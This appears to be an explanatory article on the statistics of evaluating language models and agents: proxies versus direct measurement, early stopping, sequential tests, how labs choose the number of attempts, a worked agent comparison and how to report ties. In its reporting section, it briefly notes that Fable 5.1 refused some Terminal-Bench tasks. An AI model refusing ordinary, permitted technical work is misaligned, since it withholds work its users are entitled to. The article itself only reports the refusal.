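METR's time horizon currently counts only passes and failures, but it could also use continuous scores. A continuous version would compare the agent's score with the scores people reach after different amounts of work. Suppose experts on an optimisation task reach 40 points after one hour, 60 after four and 70 after eight. An agent that reaches 60 would fail if passing required the eight-hour score of 70, but the continuous version would rate it at the four-hour level.

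The continuous measure is much more statistically efficient, since every attempt gives a length of time instead of a yes or no. But it requires knowing how people's scores rise over time, and measuring the whole curve can be much harder than measuring one point on it. It also has no advantage over pass or fail on tasks without useful intermediate scores, such as one where people score nothing until they find a bug and full marks afterwards.

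### When a proxy beats the direct measurement

A proxy's error has two parts. Its bias is the error that would remain after endless attempts, and its variance comes from the limited number actually made. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Direct measurement on random questions has no bias, so a proxy is better when

bias² + variance of the proxy < variance of the direct measurement at the same cost.

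A proxy that is always 2 points off and has almost no variance has a squared error of about 4. At a success rate of 50%, a single direct attempt has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the average of n attempts at different random questions has a variance of 2,500/n. This variance equals the proxy's squared error when n = 625.

An evaluator who can afford only 100 attempts has a standard error of 5 points and should use the proxy if it costs no more than that. One who can afford 2,500 has a standard error of 1 point and should measure directly. The break-even point of 625 attempts costs about $6 at one cent each and $16,600 at Fable 5.2's $26.54, so the same proxy can be pointless for a cheap model and valuable for an expensive one. (The earlier estimate that tinyBenchmarks is worth 400 random questions is lower because its 2 points are an average. Some of its errors are larger, and squaring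 gives those more weight.)

The test also shows that a method much more accurate than random questions on familiar models can be much less accurate on a new, stronger one. The regression in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was off by 13.6 points on average, which implies a mean squared error of at least 185, while a score from fifty random attempts has a variance of at most 50.

When comparing two models, what matters is the difference between their biases. If a proxy overstates both scores by 2 points, the gap is exactly right. If it overstates one by 2 and understates the other by 2, the gap is wrong by 4. For a proxy whose typical error is 2 points, the table shows how much depends on the correlation between the two models' errors. The last column uses the two simulated models from an earlier section, which are 1.33 points apart, and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve:

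| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the gap | Direct attempts per model for the same precision | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 points | 625 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 1,250 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 6,250 | 93% |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 100% |

With uncorrelated errors, the proxy ranks the better model first only 68% of the time, and rerunning it doesn't correct a wrong ranking. A proxy is therefore of little use for detecting gaps smaller than its bias, unless both models share that bias. Two versions of one model probably share most of it, but a new model and the older one it might replace may not, especially if the proxy was calibrated on models like the older one.

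An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the proxy and direct measurement. Polo and colleagues combine the two, giving the direct score a weight of

bias² / (bias² + variance of the direct score)

and the proxy the rest. With a 2-point bias and 100 direct attempts, the direct score gets a weight of 14%, and the typical error is 1.9 points, slightly better than the proxy alone. With 2,500 attempts, the weight rises to 80% and the error falls to 0.9 points.

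The formula requires an estimate of the proxy's bias. Polo and colleagues get one by setting aside some of the earlier models and checking how well the proxy predicts their scores. If the new model is much stronger than all the earlier ones, the proxy's bias may be larger than estimated, and the formula will give the proxy too much weight.

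## Stopping early and sending attempts where they are needed

A fixed plan assigns as many attempts to an easy comparison as to a close one. An evaluator can instead look at the results as they arrive, stop each comparison when the answer is clear, and use the remaining attempts on those still uncertain. Unlike a proxy, this keeps the original measure. But the usual tests and intervals assume that the number of attempts was chosen in advance, and they can be badly wrong if that number depends on the results.

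### Why repeated looks produce false winners

Suppose two models are equally good. The evaluator runs the usual 5% test after every 100 questions and plans to stop as soon as one model is significantly ahead. The first look has a 5% chance of producing a false winner, and each later look adds to it:

| Looks | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

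The chance after two looks is less than 10% because the second test reuses the first 100 questions. It keeps rising with more looks because the evaluator may stop during a lucky streak that would have averaged out later.

Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Standard methods produced at least one false claim in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test. When they checked only once, at a time chosen in advance, the same methods produced a false claim in less than 4% of runs.

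### Thresholds that allow for many looks

One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and raise the threshold. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's method, a method from medical trials that applies the same higher threshold at every look. With five equally spaced looks, the threshold is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power means planning for about 23% more attempts, but if the gap is real, most evaluations will stop before using them all.

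With a confidence sequence, the evaluator needs no schedule and can stop at any time, for any reason. The sequence gives a new interval after every question, and there is a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary interval offers its guarantee only at a number of questions chosen beforehand.

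Khosravi and Huo build their version from imaginary bets. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fixed share, say 25%, on model A beating model B on the next question. The money grows by 25% if only A is right, shrinks by 25% if only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $40 to 1 in 40, however long the game lasts. A second gambler bets on B in the same way. If the evaluator declares a winner only when one of the gamblers reaches $40, the chance of a false winner is at most 5%, no matter how many times the evaluator checks the results.

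This protection requires stronger evidence. Suppose exactly one of the two models got each of 60 questions right. The usual test, run once, needs a split of 38 to 22, while the gambler needs 42 to 18, a lead 1.5 times as large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that the threshold roughly doubled on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, which left one more pair of neighbouring models unresolved. With a doubled threshold, reaching 80% power at the final look takes about 2.9 times as many attempts.

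### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator who wants to measure a single score can stop once it is precise enough. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, sets out the steps for tests of programming models:

1. Choose a minimum number of runs, a target width for the interval and a token budget.
2. Complete the minimum number of runs and calculate the interval.
3. If the interval is too wide and the budget allows, do one more run and recalculate.
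4. Stop when the interval reaches the target or the budget runs out.

Without the minimum, a few lucky successes in a row at the start would end the evaluation, because the usual interval would have zero width. For right-or-wrong results, Ortin uses the Wilson interval, which still runs from 72% to 100% after ten successes in ten attempts.

Ortin tried the procedure on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, with a minimum of 30 passes and a target width of 1 point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met the target after the minimum 30 passes. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder took 67 passes, or 10,988 attempts, because its score varied more between passes.

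The target was far stricter than necessary for comparing the two models. They scored 93.4% and 82.4%, and their scores typically varied by only 1 to 2 points between passes, so one pass each would almost certainly have shown which was better on these problems. The narrow intervals apply only to these problems. By Ortin's figures, a 95% interval for Qwen2.5-Coder's score on similar problems would be about 8.5 points wide, and more passes would hardly narrow it.

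Ortin recalculates ordinary intervals after each run. This is less harmful than repeatedly testing for a winner, since an interval's width doesn't depend on which model is ahead. The evaluation can still stop too soon if the early runs vary unusually little, and Ortin advises evaluators to report the stopping rule and check how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

Looser precision targets save much more. Arviv and colleagues applied a version of the rule to 206 models that answer questions about images, using a benchmark of 14,400 questions. Reaching an interval of ±3 points took about 15% of the questions, ±2 took 30%, and ±1.5 took half.

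### Testing between two stated success rates

Some decisions require only a choice between two possibilities, such as whether a model succeeds about 80% of the time or only about 50%. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, keeps a running total of the evidence. In a worked example by sackfield, in *Wrangling Evals*, the steps are:

1. Start the total at zero.
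2. After each success, add ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, because a success is 1.6 times as likely if the rate is 80%.
3. After each failure, add ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92.
4. Choose 80% if the total reaches 2.94, and 50% if it reaches −2.94.

The limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps each kind of error to about 5%. Seven successes in a row or four failures in a row are enough for a decision.

The sequential test took between 7 and 16 attempts for each of five simulated models. Measuring the same models' success rates to within 1 point took between 1,615 and 9,578 attempts, but it provided much more information, since the sequential test gave the same verdict for models with true success rates of 95%, 88% and 75%. The sequential test's error rates hold only if the true rate is at most 50% or at least 80%. At about 66%, the total has no tendency to rise or fall, and the verdict is close to a coin toss.

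It is fairer to compare the sequential test with a test that chooses between the same two rates using a fixed number of attempts. When the two rates are close, the sequential test needs about half as many attempts on average for the same error rates. Choosing between 50% and 51%, for example, takes about 13,000 attempts on average instead of 27,000. The number of attempts still grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so a few dozen are enough only when the rates are far apart.

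### Dropping weak models in rounds

When there are many models to rank, the evaluator can test all of them cheaply and only the leaders thoroughly. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, designed Flash-HELM, the method behind the reduction of up to 200 times in HELM's computation, for this purpose:

1. Divide the ranking into tiers: 1st, 2nd to 4th, 5th to 9th, 10th to 19th, and 20th or lower.
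2. Test the new model on a sample of 20 examples and find its rank among the models already tested.
3. Allow for the likely error in a rank from so small a sample. If the model would still be in the bottom tier, stop.
4. Otherwise, continue with 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all the examples, and stop when the model is clearly too low for the next tier.

Suppose a rank from 20 examples can be wrong by six places. A model ranked 30th is then 24th at best, so its evaluation ends. A model ranked 22nd could be 16th, so it goes on to the next round.

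For seven new models, the resulting ranks were close to those from the full benchmark. A leading model goes through every round, so the method does not shorten its evaluation, and the order of the top models may still be unclear at the end. When Perlitz and colleagues resampled the full set of examples, neighbouring models often swapped places.

Khosravi and Huo's bets can add an error guarantee to this kind of elimination. The evaluator stops testing each model as soon as the bets settle whether it belongs in the top three. For 395 models on MMLU, this took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from third place. For the twenty best models alone, it took 31%.

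### Choosing which question to repeat

Within one model's evaluation, further attempts are most useful on questions with mixed results. If the evaluator cares only about these particular questions, the ideal number of attempts at each is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its success probability. If two questions have success probabilities of 50% and 98%, the first should get 78% of the attempts. This split needs 24% fewer attempts than an equal split to reach the same precision. The evaluator must then average the two questions' success rates, because pooling the attempts would give the first question too much weight.

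But nobody knows p at the start. If the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, it has a 17% chance of getting the first five attempts right, which would make the question look settled.

Hsu and Shekhar tried a related idea, using older models' results to predict which question would be most informative to ask next. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better. If the selection rule rarely picks certain questions, their answers must be weighted heavily, so the bets have to be smaller.

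### What optstop saved

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop is a free program for deciding when to stop an evaluation. After each batch of attempts, it fits a Bayesian model to the results and calculates a 97% credible interval for the score. By default, it stops the evaluation when the interval is less than 5 points wide. As a fallback, it also stops when more attempts barely narrow the interval.

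Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Three used right-or-wrong scores: GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard maths problems (about 5% correct), GPT-4o on difficult science questions (50%) and GPT-4o on MMLU (83%). The other six graded Claude Sonnet 4.5's writing from 0 to 10, either in whole numbers or on a continuous scale. Pilditch varied the quality by limiting answers to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. The program completed all of the roughly 2,000 attempts in each setting and recorded where it would have stopped:

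| Type of score | Low performance | Medium performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 318 attempts (84% saved) | 815 (59%) | about 460 (77%) |
| Whole-number grades | about 490 (75%) | 857 (57%) | 152 (92%) |
| Continuous grades | 54 (97%) | 142 (93%) | 100 (95%) |

The two approximate entries follow from the averages Pilditch reports for each row. The average saving was 81%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full result by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

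Evaluations stop sooner when scores are near either end of the scale, because those scores vary less. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. Evaluations with continuous grades stop soonest because each grade carries more information than a pass or a fail. The size of that advantage is uncertain, since the right-or-wrong settings used different benchmarks and mostly different models. The whole-number settings are harder to interpret because optstop estimates the most common grade there instead of the average. The savings in those settings also depended heavily on the order of the questions, and rose to about 96% when Pilditch shuffled them.

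Eight of the nine settings stopped because the interval was narrow enough. The ninth was the medium setting with whole-number grades, where no grade was clearly the most common. It stopped once optstop had estimated the spread of the grades precisely enough. None of the settings stopped on the fallback rule.

Optstop has a safeguard against stopping too early when a model almost never succeeds. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual width must be less than 1 point. No setting in the main experiment scored low enough to activate the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it on simulated results with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, optstop continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

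For that test, Pilditch activated the safeguard at 10% instead of the default 1%. An evaluator looking for rare successes may need to do the same, because an early estimate of 2.7% would be too high to activate it at the default. The safeguard also doesn't apply to success rates near 100%. In a safety test, the evaluator should therefore count harmful answers as successes, because optstop may otherwise stop before any of the rare harmful answers appear.

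### What the savings are measured against

The 81% saving is relative to a plan of ten attempts per question. Asking each question once would have saved 90% without any special software. The nine settings took about 3,400 attempts in total, nearly twice as many as one pass over each benchmark. Compared with a plan of three attempts per question, optstop would have saved about 37%.

In four of the settings, optstop stopped before it had tried every question once, so skipping questions accounted for much of the saving. Pilditch also took plain averages of the same number of attempts in random orders, and these stayed close to the full result as well. An evaluator who had guessed the right number of attempts would therefore have done about as well with a fixed plan, but optstop removes the need to guess.

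Pilditch's 94% intervals seem to describe only the questions tested. In a simulation, they contained the true average for the wider family of questions only about 80% of the time. Data noise and prediction noise were equally large there, so an interval that ignored data noise would be too narrow by a factor of √2 and would contain the true value 82% of the time, very close to the observed rate.

Running attempts in parallel reduces the saving a little. In one live test, the evaluation ended after 259 attempts instead of the predicted 247, because some were already in progress when optstop triggered the stop. With 100 agents running at once at Fable 5.2's average price of $26.54 per attempt, an evaluator could pay about $2,650 for attempts that finish after that point.

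### What remains for a 1-point gap

Detecting a 1-point gap between two models with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.25 points for each score. A 97% interval that is 5 points wide has a standard error of about 1.15 points. By the inverse-square law, each model then needs about 21 times as many attempts. The table leaves out the whole-number grades, since optstop doesn't estimate their average:

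| Setting | Attempts for a 5-point interval | Attempts per model for a 1-point gap | Saving on a 2,000-attempt plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, low | 318 | 6,600 | none |
| Right or wrong, medium | 815 | 17,000 | none |
| Right or wrong, high | about 460 | 9,600 | none |
| Continuous, low | 54 | 1,100 | 44% |
| Continuous, medium | 142 | 3,000 | none |
| Continuous, high | 100 | 2,100 | none |

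In five of the six settings, all 2,000 attempts would be too few. The average deviation of 0.006, or 0.6 points, also matters more here because it is small compared with a 5-point interval but more than half of a 1-point gap.

The factor of 21 may be somewhat too high. When Pilditch narrowed the target from 20 points to 5 in another test, the number of attempts rose about fivefold, from 117 to 608, rather than the 16-fold expected from the inverse-square law. But some of those evaluations had stopped after only a few dozen attempts, when the prior still strongly affected the interval. The law should be more accurate with hundreds or thousands of attempts. Even the fivefold rise reduced the saving from 92% to 59%.

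Arviv and colleagues found the same limit when they compared 1,000 pairs of leading models. Stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the models were more than 2 points apart, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark.

The evaluator regained much of the saving when they could also stop after showing that two models were within 2 points of each other. If two models are equal and succeed about half the time, 13,100 attempts per model give an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points, a third of the 39,200 needed to detect a 1-point gap. A company that wouldn't switch models for a gain of less than 2 points can stop there and keep the cheaper one.

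## Choosing a measure, and what evaluators choose

In practice, evaluators usually repeat questions more when they have few of them, and less when each attempt is expensive. Artificial Analysis follows this pattern in the November 2026 version of its index (v5.0.1). The last two columns of the table give the largest standard error each design allows, in points, first for these exact questions and then for questions of the same kind:

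| Benchmark | Questions | Attempts each | Total attempts | These questions | Their kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 1 | 657 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (open-source code) | 132 | 3 | 396 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
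| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 3 | 210 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| CritPt v2 (physics problems) | 40 | 5 | 200 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical tasks) | 66 | 3 | 198 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 1 | 91 | – | – |

These limits come from √(0.25/n), where n is the number of attempts in the first case and the number of questions in the second. Actual errors are usually smaller. The office projects have no entry because their result is a rating rather than a percentage, and the rating is based partly on comparisons between agents' work.

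With the index's weights, the first eight benchmarks give the overall score a standard error of at most about 0.85 points on these exact questions. In the worst case, two models would need to be about 2.4 points apart to differ significantly, before counting noise from the office projects. More than a third of that worst-case variance comes from the 210 attempts at Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 15% of the weight, and about 2% comes from the 3,000 factual questions.

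Outside the index, the firm also runs AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks. It runs each task five times and reports pass^5. Five attempts are the minimum for that metric, so the standard error on these tasks can be as high as 5.6 points. The average accuracy from the same 400 attempts would have a standard error of at most 2.5 points.

### Sixteen passes, or one

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, repeats short tests much more often. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. It uses results from outside sources for benchmarks that would be too expensive for it to run.

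Sixteen passes over GPQA Diamond make 3,168 attempts, so the model's own randomness contributes at most 0.9 points to the standard error. Epoch AI reported 55% for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 3 points. Most of that error must come from having only 198 questions. Anthropic had reported 65% for the same model. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings, so more attempts would not remove it.

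When writers for Epoch AI's newsletter compared companies that host the same open models, they ran GPQA Diamond four times per model and host. They say 8 to 32 runs are usual, but they chose four because of the cost. Four runs were enough to expose some serious faults, such as hosts that cut answers short. In a separate test, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, but the differences were not significant with so few questions.

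Evaluators often run expensive agent benchmarks only once. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each agent once on 305 long computer tasks. They followed an earlier benchmark, OSWorld, and suggest that it used a single run because a run can cost thousands of dollars and because scores on more than 300 tasks should vary little between runs. At their prices, one run costs $46 to $2,900, depending on the agent.

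The second reason is weaker for close comparisons. A score near 77% from one pass over 305 tasks has a standard error of up to 2.4 points. Two such agents need to be about 4.7 points apart to differ significantly, by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons in the section on dividing the budget. The six best agents on OSWorld-Pro score between 74.4% and 77.7%, so one pass isn't enough to rank them.

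### Three repeats, or thirty

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) measured how consistently seven models answered 975 questions, sampling three answers to each question. Three answers can partly agree, whereas two can only match or differ. The paper describes three as a compromise with cost that can reveal large inconsistencies but can't measure small ones precisely. For example, a model that gives its usual answer to a question 90% of the time has a 73% chance of giving it all three times, which would make it look perfectly consistent.

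Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, sampled 30 answers to each question, and another 30 after adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. In a trial, their estimates settled after about 20 answers, and they chose 30 to be cautious. Their measure compares two distributions of answers to the same question, so they need a good estimate for every question. An average over hundreds of questions doesn't require a good estimate for each one, because the errors on individual questions largely cancel out.

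### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports scores averaged over five attempts per task unless it states otherwise. Anthropic used 10 or 15 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points, and 10 or 12 on Terminal-Bench-Science, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

The two benchmarks have almost the same number of tasks, so the difference between their published figures probably comes from how each was calculated. Treating every attempt at Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a separate question gives 1.6 to 1.9 points, very close to the published range. The same method gives at most 1.9 points for Terminal-Bench-Science, so the larger published figure must include differences between tasks. A reader who compared the two figures could wrongly conclude that Terminal-Bench 4.0 was twice as precise.

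The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement give one number per model and benchmark, without error bars. Each is the model's highest score across effort settings, which tends to overstate its ability (the winner's curse). If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would be 2.3 points too high on average. OpenAI does give two figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

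Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, publishes the cost of some evaluations. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 35.0% across five AI research tasks for $1,481, while Claude Opus 5 scored 32.1% for $1,886. Fable 5.1 led on four of the five tasks. If the two models were equally good, one of them would lead on at least four tasks 37.5% of the time, so the cost difference is more informative than the 3-point lead.

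### Six questions to ask before running anything

The right number of attempts depends on what the score is for. An evaluator can work it out by answering these questions in order:

1. What decision depends on the score? If every plausible result would lead to the same decision, the evaluation isn't worth running.
2. What is the smallest gap that would change the decision? This determines the standard error that the test needs.
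3. Is the claim about these questions or about others of their kind? Repeats alone can settle only a claim about these questions.
4. What does an attempt cost, including the sandbox and the grader? What would a new question cost? Together with a pilot's estimates of the noise, these prices give the best number of attempts per question.
5. How much harm would a wrong answer do in each direction? The usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 20% chance of missing a real gap are only conventions.
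6. Is a proxy available, and does anyone know its bias for models like these? If the bias is unknown, the evaluator can't tell whether the proxy is better than a few direct attempts.

The table gives typical answers for four common uses of evaluation:

| Purpose | Gap that matters | Worse mistake | Reasonable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening many models | 10 points or more | Dropping a good model | Average accuracy, one attempt at each of 100 or more questions |
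| Ranking close rivals | 1 to 3 points | Announcing a false winner | Paired average accuracy on the full benchmark |
| Testing a training change | 1 point or less | Adopting many useless changes | Paired scores on fixed questions, with repeats |
| Clearing a safety threshold | Distance from the threshold | Passing a dangerous model | Upper limit on the failure rate, over varied prompts |

Screening can be cheap because a model that passes by luck will be tested again. Suppose an evaluator gives every candidate the same 100 questions once and drops those that score more than 10 points below a reference model. If scores are near 50%, a candidate as good as the reference has about a 2% chance of being dropped. At $1.84 per attempt, screening costs $184 per candidate. A smaller set of medium-difficulty tasks also suits screening.

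An evaluator comparing models that perform similarly should avoid proxies calibrated on older models, but can reduce the cost by stopping early with a method that accounts for repeated looks at the data. If the models turn out to be very close, a tie may be the most useful result.

Repeats help most when evaluating a training change, because pairing removes most of the data noise between two versions of one model. Partial credit and answer probabilities are also safer here than elsewhere, since the two versions probably share most of the bias. The main danger is running many tests. A developer who tries 40 changes that have no effect, each with a two-sided 5% test, should expect one of them to look like a significant improvement.

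A safety test has to limit the chances of both passing a dangerous model and rejecting a safe one. Requiring 299 attempts without a failure rules out a 1% failure rate, but a safe model with a true rate of 0.1% would be rejected 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 attempts gives the same protection against a dangerous model and reduces the chance of rejecting the safe one to 8%. The evaluator must choose the rule in advance, since adding attempts after the first failure would weaken the protection.

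Varied prompts matter more than repeats in this kind of test. Anthropic ran about 4,150 investigations in its automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour, but only two for each starting scenario. Even then, a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, as a clarification added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out.

### A $5,000 comparison of two agents

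Suppose a company wants an agent to do office work on a computer and has $5,000 for testing. It is considering Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 76.4% and 74.4% in a single pass of OSWorld-Pro. Sonnet cost $2.47 per task and Luna $0.51. The company's work resembles the benchmark's tasks, and each failed task costs it $40 in staff time.

Sonnet costs $1.96 more per task, so to break even its failure rate must be lower by 1.96/40, or 4.9 percentage points. The company also cares about tasks of this kind in general, not just the 305 in the benchmark.

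Grading with OSWorld-Pro's most accurate automatic judge adds about 82 cents to the price of an attempt, or about $250 for all 305 tasks. With grading, one attempt by each agent at a single task costs $4.62 in total, and a full pass by both agents costs about $1,400.

The company starts with a pilot in which both agents attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks twice, for $924. Suppose the results give a within-question variance of 0.06 for each agent. The company also calculates how much the difference between the agents' success rates varies from task to task. After it subtracts the part due to having only two attempts, the variance is 0.077. (These pilot results are invented.) The formula for paired comparisons then predicts the precision of the full test:

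| Passes by each agent | Total cost | Standard error of the difference | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,400 | 2.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 2 | $2,800 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 3 | $4,200 | 2.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 8 | $11,300 | 1.7 points | 4.9 points |
| No limit | – | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |

The pilot's attempts count towards the first two passes. Its estimates are rough, since a variance estimated from 100 tasks could easily be off by a third. The gap that three passes can detect might therefore be between about 4.8 and 6.1 points.

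Detecting the break-even gap would probably take eight passes, which would cost more than twice the budget. Adding tasks would be more efficient, because one attempt by each agent at about 640 tasks would be enough. But the company would have to create nearly 340 new tasks, and after paying for the attempts it would have less than $5 to spend on each, too little to pay someone to write and check a task with around nine dependent steps.

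A proxy wouldn't solve the problem either. OSWorld-Pro divides each task into smaller goals, so the company could use partial credit at no extra cost. Luna completed 93.2% of feasible goals and Sonnet 89.2%, but Sonnet finished more whole tasks. Staff have to step in whenever a task is unfinished, so partial credit could favour the wrong agent.

The company could also use Luna as a cheaper judge, at about 5 cents per attempt. Five passes would then cost $4,700 and detect a gap of 5.1 points. But Luna agreed with people on 91.2% of the smaller goals, compared with 94.1% for the better judge. Luna would also be grading its own work, and nobody has measured how that would affect the gap between these two agents.

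The company therefore decides to stop after two passes, because a third would cost $1,400 and shrink the smallest detectable gap by only 0.4 points. Suppose Sonnet finishes 2 points ahead, as in the published results. The 95% interval for its lead runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points, which includes zero, so the result doesn't establish which model is better. If every gap was equally plausible before the test, there is about a 9% chance that Sonnet's true lead exceeds the 4.9 points needed to break even.

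The company should choose Luna and keep the remaining $2,200. It can report that the agents didn't differ significantly, but it hasn't shown that they are equally good. If Sonnet had finished 5 points ahead, the company would have been much less sure which to choose, but a wrong choice would probably have cost less. Each point between the true gap and the break-even gap is worth only 40 cents per task.

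### When to report a tie

A numbered ranking implies that the evaluator knows the order. An ordinary leaderboard would have given every model in the LeetCode experiment by Zhou and colleagues its own rank, although most neighbouring models could not be statistically distinguished. Buyers may then pay more for a model whose higher rank is due to luck, and developers may copy methods that didn't help.

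When agents tie, readers also have reason to compare them on other differences, such as price. The six leading agents on OSWorld-Pro cost between $0.51 and $9.56 per task. The most expensive, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 0.4 points more than the cheapest, Luna. For most buyers, the nineteenfold difference in price should matter more than the order of the scores.

Ties don't always divide models into neat groups. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives scores with margins of error for five agents on professional tasks. Assuming that the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, no two neighbours differ significantly, but every pair at least two places apart does:

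| Agent | Score | Possible rank among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% ± 3.9 | 1–2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45.0% ± 4.1 | 1–3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% ± 4.0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.4% ± 3.9 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.0% ± 3.8 | 4–5 |

Fable 5 is tied with both Gemini and Opus 4.8, but Gemini is significantly better than Opus 4.8. Giving each agent a range of ranks shows that difference, which putting the top three in one group would hide. A paired comparison of the results on each task might also distinguish some agents with adjacent ranks.

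The main objection to reporting ties is that readers have to choose a model, so they want a ranking. This is fair, since a lead that isn't significant is still evidence. If every gap was equally plausible beforehand, a model that leads by one standard error of the difference has an 84% chance of being better. Someone choosing between two equally priced models should take the leader, and a leaderboard that listed them alphabetically would omit useful information.

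Ties are also easy to abuse, because an evaluator who makes fewer attempts will find more of them. A developer whose model is 4 points behind can run one small test and announce that the model is statistically tied with the leader. A leaderboard can address both problems by listing models in order of score, giving each a range of possible ranks, and stating the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.

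### What to publish with a score

To let others judge a score's precision, a report should state:

- the number of questions, the number of attempts at each, and whether the evaluator chose these numbers in advance or used a stopping rule
- the metric, including the value of k for pass@k or pass^k
- the standard error, how the evaluator calculated it, and whether it applies to these questions or their kind
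- for a comparison, the difference between the models and an interval for that difference
- the model version, temperature, effort setting, scaffold and hosting company
- how the evaluator counted refusals, timeouts and technical errors
- the total cost, including grading

Some of these details can change a score more than random noise does. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. When Fable 5.1 refused a task, Vals AI sent it to another Claude model. Counting the refused tasks as failures lowered the score on an older version of Terminal-Bench from 85.0% to 79.0%. Readers who don't know which rule an evaluator used could easily mistake that 6-point difference for a difference in ability.

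Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting the variance between questions and the variance between attempts at the same question. Other evaluators can then predict how much repeats would help on the same benchmark without running a pilot.

The full results table is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can use it to calculate either kind of standard error or to switch from average accuracy to another metric. Zhou and colleagues released theirs for all 16 models.
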